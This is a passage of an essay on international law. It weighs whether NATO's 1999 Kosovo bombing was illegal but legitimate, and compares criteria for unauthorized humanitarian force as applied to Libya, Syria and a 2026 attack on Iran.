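The British barrister Mark Littman, a fierce critic of the war, disputes the first two. In *Kosovo*, he points out that the KLA had provoked much of the fighting in early 1999, and that Yugoslav forces began expelling Albanians from the province on a huge scale only after the bombing started. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said in April 1999 that "we knew there were going to be some horrendous atrocities". Germany's defence minister produced what he said was an earlier Serbian plan for the expulsions, called Operation Horseshoe.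 But a retired German general, Heinz Loquai, concluded that someone in Germany had fabricated it from ordinary Bulgarian intelligence reports.

Littman's evidence weakens the claim that NATO was stopping a mass expulsion already under way, but it counts less against the claim that a catastrophe was coming. The Security Council had warned of one six months before the bombing, and KLA attacks could not justify killing villagers. Littman says that almost all the people displaced in 1998 had gone home by the end of the year, which suggests that the crisis could ease without bombing. But by January the Yugoslav army had returned in large numbers.

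It is even harder to tell whether peaceful means had run out. The Rambouillet draft would have given NATO troops access to all of Yugoslavia and immunity from its courts, and would have set up a meeting after three years to settle Kosovo's future on the basis of "the will of the people". Littman says that NATO had to drop these demands, and the plan that Milosevic accepted in June put the foreign presence under UN auspices. That suggests a better offer might have succeeded in March. Defenders of the bombing can reply that Milosevic accepted the June terms only because of it, and neither view can be tested.

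Brownlie argued that the way NATO fought also ruled out calling the campaign humanitarian. To protect its pilots, the alliance bombed from about 15,000 feet, where it could do little to stop police from burning houses. Greenwood answered that NATO had no ground force nearby that could have fought its way in, so its only hope was to make the war too damaging for Milosevic to continue. This explains NATO's choice, but in making the argument Greenwood also concedes that the bombing could not directly protect the people it was meant to help.

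### Whether a breach can start a new rule

Two prominent European lawyers agreed that the war was illegal but disagreed about how much this mattered. In *NATO, the UN and the Use of Force*, Bruno Simma (1999), a German scholar who later became a judge on the International Court of Justice, wrote that "only a thin red line" separated NATO's action from legality. He stressed that the case for acting was convincing and that NATO had tied itself to the Security Council's resolutions as closely as it could. He feared that NATO would turn the exception into a general policy, and he thought the way to reduce that danger was to spell out what made Kosovo unusual.

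Antonio Cassese, an Italian judge at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, thought this was too lenient. Earlier governments that broke the ban on force had at least pretended to act in self-defence, but Cassese (1999), in *Ex iniuria ius oritur*, observed that NATO had offered no justification based on the Charter. He added that powerful states that escaped censure once would probably act the same way again, and that calling the war exceptional would not stop them.

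Yet Cassese also believed that the war was morally right and that a new rule might grow out of the breach. It would allow force under six conditions:

- Crimes against humanity are killing hundreds or thousands of people.
- The government is responsible and defies international bodies, or it has lost control and refuses outside help.
- Disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Security Council from acting.
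- Peaceful means have failed.
- A group of states decides to act, rather than one dominant power, and most UN members support it or at least do not oppose it.
- The group uses force only to stop the atrocities, and ends it once they stop.

Cassese thought that Kosovo largely fitted this list, but some of his evidence was weak. He wrote that the Council had acted unanimously in 1998, although China had abstained on all three resolutions and Russia on the last. He also inferred that most UN members did not strongly oppose the war from the vote of 26 March and the lack of any call for an urgent meeting of the General Assembly. That was a reasonable guess during the bombing. A few months later, after looking at how states had reacted, he concluded that it was "premature to maintain that a customary rule has emerged".

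His general idea is still sound, but a new rule on force is harder to establish than most new rules. If the ban, or at least its core, is a peremptory norm, states would have to accept the exception as peremptory too.

### Approval after the fact

On 10 June 1999, the day the bombing ended, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1244 by fourteen votes to none, with China abstaining. The resolution set up a UN administration for Kosovo and authorized an international military force, which NATO would lead. The French lawyer Alain Pellet argued that the Council had thereby endorsed the results of the war, and that it could not seriously have endorsed the results of a crime.

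The argument has some force, because the Council was authorizing NATO to secure what it had just fought for. But the resolution did not approve the bombing, and Greenwood reports that no state in the Council's debate described it as approval. Russia and China still called the war unlawful. The Council can enlist states to deal with the aftermath of a war without deciding that they were entitled to fight it. As Simma pointed out, it often has to build on situations that somebody created illegally. If doing so implied approval, any member that thought a war unlawful would have to oppose the peacekeepers sent in after it.

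The International Court of Justice never settled the question, because it found that it had no jurisdiction over Yugoslavia's claims. In June 1999 it refused to order a halt to the bombing and removed the cases against Spain and the United States from its list. It said that it was "profoundly concerned" and that the bombing raised "very serious issues of international law", but neither side can fairly treat those remarks as a ruling. It dismissed the other eight cases in 2004.

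### What states have said since

In September 1999 the foreign ministers of the Group of 77, which then had 132 developing countries as members, used their *Ministerial Declaration* (1999) to reject the right that Britain and Belgium had claimed. The Non-Aligned Movement rejected it too in April 2000. The movement's first statement on the war, in April 1999, is weaker evidence of opposition than critics sometimes suggest, because it called for an end to all hostilities without expressly saying that NATO had broken the law.

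Greenwood gives less weight to such declarations than to what states do in crises. That is usually sensible, since governments often endorse principles that they later ignore. But the ministers, who represented about two-thirds of the world's states, were responding to an actual war that had ended three months earlier, and no comparable declaration supported an exception.

A state could reject the right and still accept changes in the law. In a General Assembly debate that October, one delegate agreed that the law had to adapt to new conditions, but wanted states to do this "collectively and on the solid basis of the Charter" (United Nations, 1999). World leaders roughly followed this approach when they adopted the Responsibility to Protect in 2005. They agreed that states must shield their people from mass atrocities, but left any decision to use force to the Security Council.

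Few governments have claimed a right of humanitarian intervention since Kosovo. Britain, the main one, repeated the claim over Syria. When the United States bombed Syria in April 2017, many governments approved or kept quiet, but Franchini and Tzanakopoulos found their statements as unclear about the law as NATO's had been in 1999. Allies could have used Britain's argument to defend the 2026 attack on Iran, which American officials had presented partly as protection for Iranian civilians, but Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands did not.

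The evidence therefore supports Brownlie and Chinkin on the legal question. NATO's war was unlawful when it began, neither the Security Council nor the International Court of Justice made it lawful later, and states have not created an exception since. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos go further and call Kosovo a precedent against humanitarian intervention. They are right about the claim that such intervention is lawful, which most states rejected once it was made openly. But states judged the war itself less harshly. No UN body condemned it as unlawful, and several governments that objected to the bombing still voted against the Russian draft resolution.

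## What "illegal but legitimate" means and whether it holds together

People who accept that NATO's war was unlawful can still say that it was right. *The Kosovo Report* (2000), by the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, gave the best-known version of this view when it called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". A British parliamentary committee reached a similar view the same year. The phrase is consistent, but its implications are unclear. It might mean that NATO deserved less blame, that NATO was protesting against a bad law, or that NATO was trying to improve the law by breaking it.

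### The Kosovo Commission

Sweden's prime minister, Göran Persson, announced the commission in August 1999, two months after the bombing ended, because he worried that nobody had analysed the conflict independently. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, endorsed the idea. Sweden's government chose only the two chairmen. They were Richard Goldstone, a South African judge and former chief prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, and Carl Tham, who headed the Olof Palme International Center in Stockholm. Goldstone and Tham invited eleven others to serve in a personal capacity, including the American lawyer Richard Falk and the Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff.

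The Russian and Palestinian members attended only the first meeting and did not sign the report. Seven of the remaining eleven members came from NATO countries. This makes the verdict a poor guide to what the rest of the world thought, though it is no argument against the commission's reasoning. Yugoslavia and the United States refused to cooperate. Yugoslavia accused Goldstone of anti-Serb bias, and the United States would help only if the commission confined itself to Yugoslav abuses.

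The commission, which used only public documents, found the war illegal because the Security Council had not approved it beforehand. It called the war justified because "all diplomatic avenues had been exhausted" and because the war had freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of Serbian oppression.

The claim that diplomacy had been exhausted is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. In its chapter on law, the commission says that the negotiations fell short of the duty to seek a peaceful settlement, and that NATO did not make "a maximal effort" at the UN. NATO never took the matter to the General Assembly, which has no veto, probably because it would not have won the two-thirds majority it needed. The commission did think that Belgrade and the Kosovo Albanians wanted incompatible things, so better diplomacy might have failed too, but that does not show that diplomacy had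 been exhausted.

The other reason depends on how the war turned out. NATO's declared aim was to prevent ethnic cleansing, and the commission says NATO failed. More than half of Kosovo's Serbs then fled or were driven out, despite 40,000 foreign soldiers being there. Liberating the Albanian majority was still a great good, and a negotiated deal would probably have left them under Serbian police. But a government deciding whether to bomb cannot know the result, so it needs a justification that would hold even if the war went worse than planned.

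### How the commission wanted to close the gap

The commission did not want "illegal but legitimate" to become a permanent category. It feared that governments that respected the law would abandon victims of atrocities, while those that ignored it would weaken the ban on force and the authority of the Security Council. It thought that doing nothing about Kosovo would also have weakened the UN, probably more than intervening did.

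It warned against arguing that the Council had implicitly authorized the war in its earlier resolutions on Kosovo. If states could read permission for war into mild resolutions, permanent members would start vetoing them.

The commission proposed three steps instead. It drafted principles for judging interventions and wanted the General Assembly to adopt them as a declaration. UN members would then amend the Charter so that the Council could act on a "serious violation of human rights" without having to call it a threat to international peace. The commission also wanted some limit on the veto in extreme humanitarian crises.

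The commission expected resistance from the many formerly colonized states that suspected humanitarian intervention was a new name for Western domination, and from several important countries that did not want a rule that might oblige them to intervene. Both groups got their way, since the Responsibility to Protect left decisions about force to the Security Council and UN members have never amended the Charter as the commission hoped. Anyone who calls an intervention "illegal but legitimate" today therefore still has to explain what that means.

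### Less blame for the same breach

Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, gave the most modest explanation. Asked whether the Kosovo war was unlawful, he answered "Yes and no", according to Keohane's *Introduction* to a 2003 collection of essays on humanitarian intervention. The war violated Article 2(4), but its result was consistent with the law's purpose. Franck thought UN bodies act like a jury in such cases, weighing the facts and deciding whether a nominal breach deserves punishment.

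Franck (2003), in *The Use of Force in International Law*, puts the burden of proof on the state that seeks leniency for using force. It must show that the necessity was extreme, its motives honest, its means proportionate and its aims reasonable. A state that says it is preventing a humanitarian catastrophe must also have "clean hands and no ulterior motives". The International Court of Justice, the UN's political bodies, regional organizations and the public all help judge whether the state has met these conditions.

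The commission found that NATO sincerely wanted to avoid another Bosnia, where Serb forces had massacred about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. It found that the alliance also wanted to show that its threats were credible and to prevent a wave of migration. Almost no government could meet a clean hands test that required it to have no self-interest, so it is more useful to ask whether self-interest made the rescue worse. NATO's may have, because an alliance worried about its credibility finds it harder to withdraw a threat and keep negotiating.

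The Security Council was also a flawed judge of the war, because five of the twelve votes against Russia's draft condemnation came from NATO members, who were in effect judging their own conduct. Even so, no UN body censured NATO and most governments soon worked with it in Kosovo, so "reduced blame" fairly describes how states treated the war.

Reduced blame still falls short of legitimacy, because a defendant who gets a light sentence has done wrong. Franck sometimes goes further. He believes the UN Charter changes as UN bodies apply it, and he lists Kosovo among the uses of force that the system has "condoned". On that view, enough lenient verdicts would eventually make such wars legal. The legal scholar Jure Vidmar avoids this result by distinguishing excuses from justifications. An excuse reduces responsibility but leaves the act wrongful, so excused force cannot count as practice towards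 a new customary rule. This is the better way to defend leniency, because it lets states forgive an act without permitting similar acts in future.

### Civil disobedience by states

In *Toward an International Rule of Law*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2005) notes that a state can propose an amendment to customary law only by breaking the existing rule. To tell such a state from an ordinary law-breaker, he borrows the standards that people apply to civil disobedience. The state must break the law openly, accept the legal consequences, and be prepared to have the same rules applied to it as to everyone else.

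NATO's members bombed openly, but they denied that they were breaking the law, so this was not open lawbreaking. Littman quotes several British ministers who made this denial, including the defence secretary, George Robertson, who was "in no doubt" that NATO was acting within international law. A defender could point out that American civil rights protesters also argued that the constitution protected them. But a government that sincerely believes its war is lawful should defend it as lawful, and can't also claim credit for disobeying the law.

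NATO did worse at accepting the legal consequences. When Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, they contested the Court's jurisdiction. They were entitled to do so, but a protester who avoided trial this way would not be accepting the consequences of the protest.

Several governments failed the test of living under the same rules as everyone else when they insisted that Kosovo must not become a precedent. Britain came closest to meeting it, because it had told its allies in general terms when using force for humanitarian reasons would be lawful.

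Miller's *International Civil Disobedience* applies a similar theory to military intervention and adds that the state must act from conscience and prefer non-violence. The comparison with civil disobedience is most strained here, because a protester who blocks a road mostly risks her own arrest, whereas NATO's bombs killed civilians who had no say. A government that took the idea seriously would admit the breach on the first day, agree to be judged by the Court, offer to compensate the civilians it harmed, and say when its rivals could break the law on the same grounds.

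### Breaking the law to improve it

The philosopher Allen Buchanan holds law-breakers to a stricter standard. International law has no legislature and is hard to change by treaty or custom, so bad rules can last a long time. Defenders of illegal reform point to the Nuremberg trials, which were arguably unlawful at the time but greatly improved the law. In *Reforming the international law of humanitarian intervention* (2003), Buchanan places Kosovo in a series of illegal wars that had plausible moral justifications, after the Indian, Vietnamese and Tanzanian interventions of the 1970s. Kosovo differed because it led people to debate whether the law itself was deficient.

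To justify breaking a rule as reform, a state must show that the rule it proposes would probably be better. According to Keohane, Buchanan concludes that NATO failed this test because it offered no better alternative to requiring Security Council approval. Someone could still defend the war on grounds of "simple moral necessity", the claim that basic moral values can outweigh the duty to obey the law. Buchanan treats this claim separately from reform.

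The Kosovo Commission drew the opposite lesson from the same facts, writing that NATO had "wisely avoided staking out any doctrinal claims". Which of them is right depends on what NATO wanted. A state that seeks leniency should say that its case is exceptional, since this leaves the rule intact. A state that claims to be disobeying on principle, or reforming the law, has to offer a rule that others can use too. Most NATO governments called Kosovo exceptional, so they can ask for reduced blame or plead moral necessity but cannot present themselves as reformers.

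### Objections to separating legitimacy from legality

One objection is that states need law because they disagree about morality. As Just Security points out, one leader may think an act morally required that another thinks immoral. Buchanan argues in *From Nuremburg to Kosovo* that someone who breaks the law on moral grounds is not necessarily imposing a merely personal view, because others can examine the reasons. He is right about the worst cases. Governments that massacre their own people rarely defend massacre, and usually deny that it is happening or say that foreigners would make matters worse. But agreeing that a massacre is wrong does not settle who may bomb the country to stop it, which is where states most need a shared rule.

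Another objection is that only strong states can use the exception. In a speech printed in the commission's report, Nelson Mandela recalled that Sierra Leone had "seemed a virtually forsaken place" while NATO prepared to act over Kosovo. Nigeria sent troops there, but the weapons and money that Western powers had promised never arrived. The commission thought it unrealistic to expect states to treat similar cases the same way.

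Defenders answer that failing to save some people is no reason to abandon others, and that Vietnam and Tanzania were not great powers when they intervened. This is a good defence of a single rescue but a less convincing defence of the practice. Nobody is going to bomb a nuclear power to protect its minorities, so in effect only weak governments would have to answer for their crimes.

In *Changing the rules about rules?*, Byers and Chesterman (2003) worry most about how repeated exceptions affect the ban on intervention. They think Kosovo left the law unchanged, and they accuse the United States and a small group of British and American lawyers of trying to loosen the ban by stealth. If a government thinks morality requires it to intervene, they argue, it should admit to "exceptional illegality" and make the moral case openly.

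This position is honest, but it works only while the illegality stays exceptional. Just Security lists interventions in Liberia, Sierra Leone, Kosovo and Syria as earlier cases where governments supported a war despite serious doubts about its legality. If governments come to expect forgiveness, calling each breach exceptional will do little to discourage the next. *Kosovo's Antinomies*, by the American lawyer Michael Reisman, warns that acting for the common good without formal authority "may have incalculable public costs". Such harms should still count, even though nobody can weigh them precisely against lives saved.

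In *The Lady Doth Protest Too Much*, the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi (2002) observes that most international lawyers approved of the Kosovo bombing, although most also thought it incompatible with a strict reading of the Charter. Their arguments for reconciling the two views often involved what he calls a "shallow and dangerous moralisation". If lawyers generally reasoned like this, international law would become an uncritical tool of whoever held power. Chesterman (2002), in *Legality Versus Legitimacy*, similarly notes that people in the Kosovo debates seemed to treat the law as one policy justification among others.

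Lawyers who stick to the text of the UN Charter can serve power too, since it gives five governments a veto. Pellet (2000), in *Brief Remarks on the Unilateral Use of Force*, insists that NATO's action was legitimate and that Russia and China's obstruction of the Council was not. These points answer only part of Koskenniemi's criticism, because showing that one side abused the rules does not show that the other side's moral language was sincere or that lawyers had examined it carefully.

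### When obeying the law means allowing a massacre

The best argument for accepting the gap is that people will stop respecting a law that forbids them to prevent mass murder. In 1999 Annan raised the problem in the General Assembly by recalling the Rwandan genocide. As Franck recounts it, Annan asked what a coalition should have done if it had been ready to stop the killing and a permanent member had blocked it. Annan was equally worried that such a coalition would set a precedent without any clear criterion for who could use it next.

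In 1945 France proposed letting states intervene when another country's clear violations of human rights threatened peace, and the San Francisco conference that drafted the Charter rejected the idea as too broad and vague. The gap is therefore deliberate, and lawyers cannot fill it by interpretation. But the drafters wrote before the Genocide Convention and most modern human rights law existed, and Franck fears that powerful states will discard a law too far removed from widely shared values.

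Franck and his critics both want to save the law but disagree about what endangers it more. In a case like the one Annan imagined, Franck has the better argument. Letting hundreds of thousands of people die to protect a voting procedure would be monstrous, and it would not make anyone respect the procedure. But in Rwanda itself, no coalition was waiting for permission. The Kosovo Commission admits that states are usually "eager to find excuses not to intervene", so the law seldom stops a rescue. Franck's argument applies to the few cases in which a willing and capable coalition meets a veto while people are dying. In those cases, a state does less harm to the law by admitting an exceptional breach than by pretending that its action was legal.

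### From rescuing others to protecting oneself

A March 2026 article in Just Security suggests that the "illegal but legitimate" argument has revived over Iran. It argues that many Western governments excused the American and Israeli attack because they approved of its aims and because Iran's government had lost its standing abroad, especially after killing thousands of protesters that January. The attackers also kept a "vestige of legality" by invoking self-defence. The article warns that judging wars by subjective morality puts the rule of law itself in doubt, but adds that the gap between legality and legitimacy can show where the law needs reform.

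The diagnosis fits Belgium best. Its foreign minister had conceded the breach, and its defence minister, Theo Francken, called the attack "absolutely justified" and left the legal question to lawyers. The diagnosis is only a guess about what other governments were thinking when they praised the attack's aims and avoided discussing its legality.

David Wolfson, Britain's Conservative shadow attorney general, argued that international law would be "worse than worthless" if it could not restrain Iranian "terrorism and mass murder". Sharon (2026), in *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar*, reports that Wolfson also rejected the claim that the strikes were illegal. The phrase "terrorism and mass murder" combines two justifications. The people Iran murdered in January were Iranians, so saving them would have been a rescue, while stopping Iranian terrorism and missiles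 mainly protects Israelis, Americans and their allies.

The attack is hard to defend as a rescue. President Trump first threatened Iran to protect the protesters, but the bombing began weeks after the January killings, and by then his administration was also citing Iran's nuclear programme, missiles and armed allies. Under the Kosovo Commission's principles, direct protection of the victims must be the overriding aim. The case for calling the attack legitimate therefore rests mostly on self-protection.

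There is a serious argument for extending the idea to states that act to protect themselves. A government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. If NATO could break the law to save Kosovo Albanians, it seems perverse to tell Israel to obey the law at the risk of its own people's lives. A state protecting itself is also less likely to abandon the effort partway through.

But the Charter already allows self-defence, though not an unauthorized rescue. The conditions for self-defence are largely moral, such as the lack of any peaceful alternative, so a state that fails to meet them has usually failed to make its moral case too. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, argues that self-defence has already stretched to suit the changing interests of the strongest states. A moral exception would give those states another way to justify force when they fail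 to meet conditions they had helped to loosen.

It would also remove one of the few checks on sincerity. Outsiders can ask whether a rescuer has ulterior motives. But if a state says it is protecting itself, its own interest is the whole justification, so outsiders can judge only the evidence of the threat, much of which the state keeps secret.

Goodin's requirement that everyone live under the same rules is the hardest to meet. By February 2026 Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran once, and Trump was threatening to do it again. If fear of a future attack can make an illegal first strike legitimate, Iran could have made the same argument for striking American bases that month, with better evidence that an attack was coming. The governments that excused the American and Israeli attack would have been very unlikely to accept that argument.

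They could answer that the two sides are not alike. According to Just Security, no other modern state is known to have called for another's destruction so openly and for so long while working so hard to achieve it. This difference gives Israel more reason for fear than most states have. But it does not show that bombing was the only way left to deal with the danger, and a state would have to show that even if it were rescuing someone else.

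## Choosing criteria for unauthorized force, from Kosovo to Syria

Anyone who thinks an illegal use of force can sometimes be right has to say when. Between 1999 and 2013, politicians, governments and expert panels produced at least five lists of criteria, mostly for rescuing people from their own government. The lists have a lot in common, including the criterion that a government should rule out peaceful means before it uses force. They differ much more on who decides whether a case meets the criteria, and on what happens when a veto blocks the Security Council.

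### Where the lists came from

Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, offered the first list of criteria in Chicago on 22 April 1999, a month into the Kosovo war. In *The Blair Doctrine* (Blair, 1999), he asked whether the intervening states were sure of their case, had exhausted diplomacy, could sensibly carry out a military operation, were prepared for the long term and had national interests involved. He added that these were not "absolute tests".

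The historian Lawrence Freedman had supplied ideas for the speech. In *How NATO support for military intervention came and went*, Freedman (2019) recalls his surprise that they went in almost unchanged. In *Force and the international community*, Freedman (2017) compares Blair's questions with older criteria, from the just war tradition to the tests of two American officials, Caspar Weinberger and Colin Powell, who wanted to keep the United States out of unwise wars. Blair's questions about national interests and the long term likewise help a government decide whether a war is prudent, more than whether it is permissible.

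In 2000 the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which had called the war "illegal but legitimate", proposed eleven principles. Three are thresholds that every intervention must meet: a grave enough cause, the overriding aim of protecting the victims, and a method likely to end the catastrophe quickly. The other eight affect how legitimate an intervention is. They include a serious attempt at a peaceful settlement, collective support, stricter than usual obedience to the laws of war, and a commitment to rebuild the country.

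Canada's government set up another commission that September, the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), in response to Kofi Annan's question about Rwanda. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun led it. The commission's report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), gave six criteria: right authority, just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects.

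Evans also sat on the United Nations High-level Panel of 2004, which rejected unilateral preventive strikes. The panel proposed five "criteria of legitimacy" that closely follow the ICISS list but applied them to every use of force, including force against a state that threatens its neighbours.

Britain's list is the only one of the five that a government has published as a statement of existing law. The UK government's *Chemical weapon use by Syrian regime* (2013) set three conditions for humanitarian intervention, and Britain used them again in 2018. In the UK government's *PM statement on Syria* (2018), Prime Minister Theresa May told parliament that Britain had relied on the same criteria over Kosovo.

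| List | What harm justifies force | Who may decide | What evidence | If the Security Council is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair, 1999 | Genocide, or oppression that causes massive refugee flows | The governments thinking of intervening | They must be sure of their case | No rule, only a call to make the Council work |
| Kosovo Commission, 2000 | Severe and sustained abuses, or great suffering after a state fails | The Council, or failing that a coalition with collective support | No stated standard | A coalition may act if two-thirds find that there is a catastrophe |
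| ICISS, 2001 | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, actual or expected | The Council | Impartial reports or a UN fact-finding mission | Go to the General Assembly or a regional organization |
| High-level Panel, 2004 | A clear and serious threat to a state or to people | The Council | Credible evidence of the threat | No alternative to the Council |
| United Kingdom, 2013 and 2018 | Extreme humanitarian distress on a large scale | The intervening state | Convincing evidence that the international community generally accepts | The state may act |

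### How the lists differ

Of the lists of criteria written for humanitarian intervention, the ICISS list has the narrowest grounds for using force. ICISS left out systematic racial discrimination, the imprisonment of political opponents and coups against elected governments because it thought sanctions were a better response. Blair's speech was looser. He said that regimes based on minority rule lose their legitimacy and gave South Africa as his example, but apartheid alone would not have justified an invasion under the ICISS criteria.

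ICISS put no number on "large scale" and expected few serious disagreements about it, which seems optimistic. The Kosovo Commission estimated that about 1,000 civilians had died in Kosovo by September 1998, far fewer than in Rwanda. The case for intervening in Kosovo rested mostly on what people expected to happen next. ICISS allowed for this because it thought making rescuers wait until a genocide had begun was indefensible, but it required "clear evidence" that large-scale killing was likely.

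The lists also treat self-interest differently. Blair counted a national interest as a reason to act, while the Kosovo Commission ruled out territorial and economic goals. ICISS accepted that motives would be mixed, provided that the main purpose was to stop the suffering. It suggested three signs of a good motive: several countries take part in the intervention, countries in the region support it, and the victims want it. This is sensible because outsiders can check all three but cannot inspect a government's intentions directly.

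For evidence, ICISS wanted a report from a universally respected body with no stake in the decision. The ICRC was the obvious candidate but was "absolutely unwilling" to take the role, because it has to stay out of political decisions to be able to work everywhere. ICISS settled for reports by UN agencies and missions sent by the Secretary-General, and admitted that no institution could put the facts beyond dispute in every case.

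The lists differ most on what states may do when the Security Council is blocked. The Kosovo Commission would let governments bypass the Council if they reasonably expected a veto and an appeal to the General Assembly was impractical. It suggested replacing the Council's vote with a two-thirds majority of a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition consists of states that already want to act, so the vote would be a formality. Another of the commission's criteria was that no principal UN organ had condemned the intervention. That test is easy to pass in the Security Council if one of the intervening states has a veto, because that state can block a condemnation.

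ICISS insisted that governments always seek the Council's authorization before intervening. It wanted the five permanent members to promise not to veto military action to protect civilians if it had majority support and their own vital interests were not involved. It added, fairly, that states which insist on keeping their veto are in a weak position to complain when another permanent member uses one. This applies to the United States, Britain and France, which all used force in Kosovo without authorization and have never offered to give up their vetoes.

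If the Council still failed to act, ICISS pointed to the "Uniting for Peace" procedure of 1950, under which the General Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend action by a two-thirds majority. Another possibility was for a regional organization to act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards. ICISS would not endorse anything beyond that, but it warned that other states might act anyway in a "conscience-shocking situation", and that the UN's standing would suffer if they did it well. Its members had disagreed about how much freedom to allow, and the resulting report does not answer Annan's question about a hypothetical coalition.

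### What the 2005 World Summit took out

The ICISS report reframed the debate about whether outsiders have a right to intervene by starting from each state's responsibility to protect its own people. This responsibility passes to other states when a government cannot or will not meet it. The Responsibility to Protect includes preventing atrocities and rebuilding afterwards, and allows military force only in extreme cases.

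The report appeared in December 2001, when governments were preoccupied with terrorism. The Japan Times' *Intervention based on rules* (2005) called this "exceptionally bad timing". But the idea spread, and the High-level Panel endorsed it three years later. The panel also wanted the Security Council and the General Assembly to adopt its five criteria in resolutions.

At the UN World Summit in September 2005, world leaders accepted a responsibility to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state was "manifestly failing" to protect its people and peaceful means were inadequate, they were prepared to act "through the Security Council", case by case. The summit text contains no criteria for force and no provision for acting without the Council, either of which would have helped an unauthorized intervener. It also contains no promise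 to restrain the veto. The United States did not want criteria that might limit its own decisions, and many developing countries feared that criteria would make interventions easier to justify.

The Responsibility to Protect does not support unauthorized force, though governments and commentators still sometimes cite it for that purpose. The Oxford lawyer Dapo Akande points out that the summit text gives a coalition no legal basis to act when the Council is deadlocked, and that such a proposal "would not have been approved were it suggested" (Akande (2018), in *The Legality of the UK's Air Strikes on the Assad Government*).

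### Libya and the limits of authorization

Libya in 2011 was the most important test of the summit's version. Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on Benghazi, the centre of an uprising, and he had threatened to show its defenders no mercy. The intervention began lawfully, because on 17 March the Security Council had authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but excluded a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

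Air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi within days, but the campaign lasted seven months. In April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that it was impossible to imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The African Union proposed a ceasefire, which the rebels rejected because it would have left him in place. NATO kept bombing government forces as the rebels advanced, and in October its aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled. Rebels then captured and killed him.

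Defenders of the campaign argued that civilians would never be safe while Gaddafi ruled. ICISS had anticipated part of this argument, saying that overthrowing a government was not a legitimate aim in itself, but that interveners might need to disable the government's capacity to harm its own people. These aims were hard to separate in Libya, because the army that threatened civilians also kept Gaddafi in power. But if NATO had aimed only to protect civilians, it would have had a strong reason to press the rebels to accept a ceasefire once Benghazi was safe.

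Libya also exposed a weakness in Council authorization. The mandate had no end date, and three of the states doing the bombing were permanent members, so any of the three could have vetoed an attempt to narrow or end it.

Brazil responded to the intervention in Libya with a November 2011 paper on "responsibility while protecting". It accepted that the Council could authorize force to stop atrocities, but only after peaceful means had run out. The force had to do less harm than it prevented and stay within the mandate, and the Council was to monitor how states carried it out. Western governments objected that a strict sequence of steps would delay urgent rescues. The objection was fair, and Brazil softened that requirement. Its monitoring proposal was better because it addressed what had gone wrong in Libya, but the Council never adopted it.

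When Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria that October, Russia cited NATO's actions in Libya, which gave it a respectable argument. Russia also had an ally and a naval base to protect in Syria, so it might well have used its veto anyway.

### Syria in 2013

On 21 August 2013 a chemical weapons attack killed hundreds of people in the eastern suburbs of Damascus. Britain sought a Security Council resolution authorizing force to protect civilians from such weapons. In its legal statement of 29 August, it said that if the Council was blocked again, "no practicable alternative would remain" to striking Syria.

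The House of Commons voted against military action that evening, by 285 votes to 272. Two weeks later the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to surrender its chemical weapons, and the Council endorsed it. So there was an alternative to force, although the threat of American strikes probably helped to produce it. A government that claims to have no alternative may have overlooked one. The UK government's *Syria action* (2018) says that Syria failed to honour the commitment, but the plan still led to the removal and destruction of a large declared stockpile, which would have been difficult to achieve with air strikes.

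### The British conditions applied to the strikes of April 2018

On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack hit Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Britain said the attack had killed up to 75 people and injured more than 500. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, but only Britain offered a legal justification.

Akande wrote a reply two days later at the request of Tom Watson, the deputy leader of the opposition Labour Party. He mainly objects that the law contains no right of humanitarian intervention, whatever conditions a government attaches to it. He adds that even a new custom could not override the Charter, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority. He is correct that no such right exists, for the same reasons that Kosovo did not create an exception. But he also argues that the strikes failed Britain's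 own test, an argument that would matter even to someone who thinks an illegal rescue can be right.

The government had to show convincing evidence, "generally accepted by the international community as a whole", of extreme, large-scale distress that needed urgent relief. It cited the deaths in Douma, earlier chemical attacks and the more than 400,000 people killed in the war. Akande replied that the strikes came before international inspectors could reach the site.

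The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later supported Britain's account. In 2019 it found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used in Douma, and in 2023 it blamed the Syrian air force. But a government that makes general acceptance a condition has to wait for it, and in April 2018 Syria and Russia were still denying the attack. Britain could reply, probably correctly, that Russia would have denied it whatever the inspectors found. The condition therefore cannot sensibly mean unanimity, though it could still mean waiting for the inspectors.

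Britain also cited more harm than it tried to stop. Conventional weapons had killed most of the 400,000, and the strikes were not meant to end the war. If only the distress caused by chemical weapons counts, Britain's case rests on much less suffering. Akande doubted that the strikes were designed to bring "immediate and urgent relief" even from chemical attacks. The best answer is that the government considered another such attack highly likely, and the strikes might deter it.

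**No practicable alternative.** Russia had just vetoed a plan for an independent investigation, and the government said that diplomacy and sanctions had failed since 2013. It also said that an American strike on a Syrian airbase in April 2017 had not deterred further attacks. But if that strike had failed, the government needed to explain why another would work. ICISS would have required it to show reasonable prospects of success. The British list has no separate condition for this, although force that saved nobody would hardly meet its requirement that force be necessary "if lives are to be saved".

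Akande suggested that Britain could have gone to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure. The Assembly had already acted on Syria despite the deadlock in the Security Council, voting 105 to 15 in December 2016 to create a body to collect evidence of crimes there. A two-thirds majority for bombing would have been much harder to get, but Britain could have asked for a finding on the facts, and a failed vote would have shown how far other states were from accepting its case.

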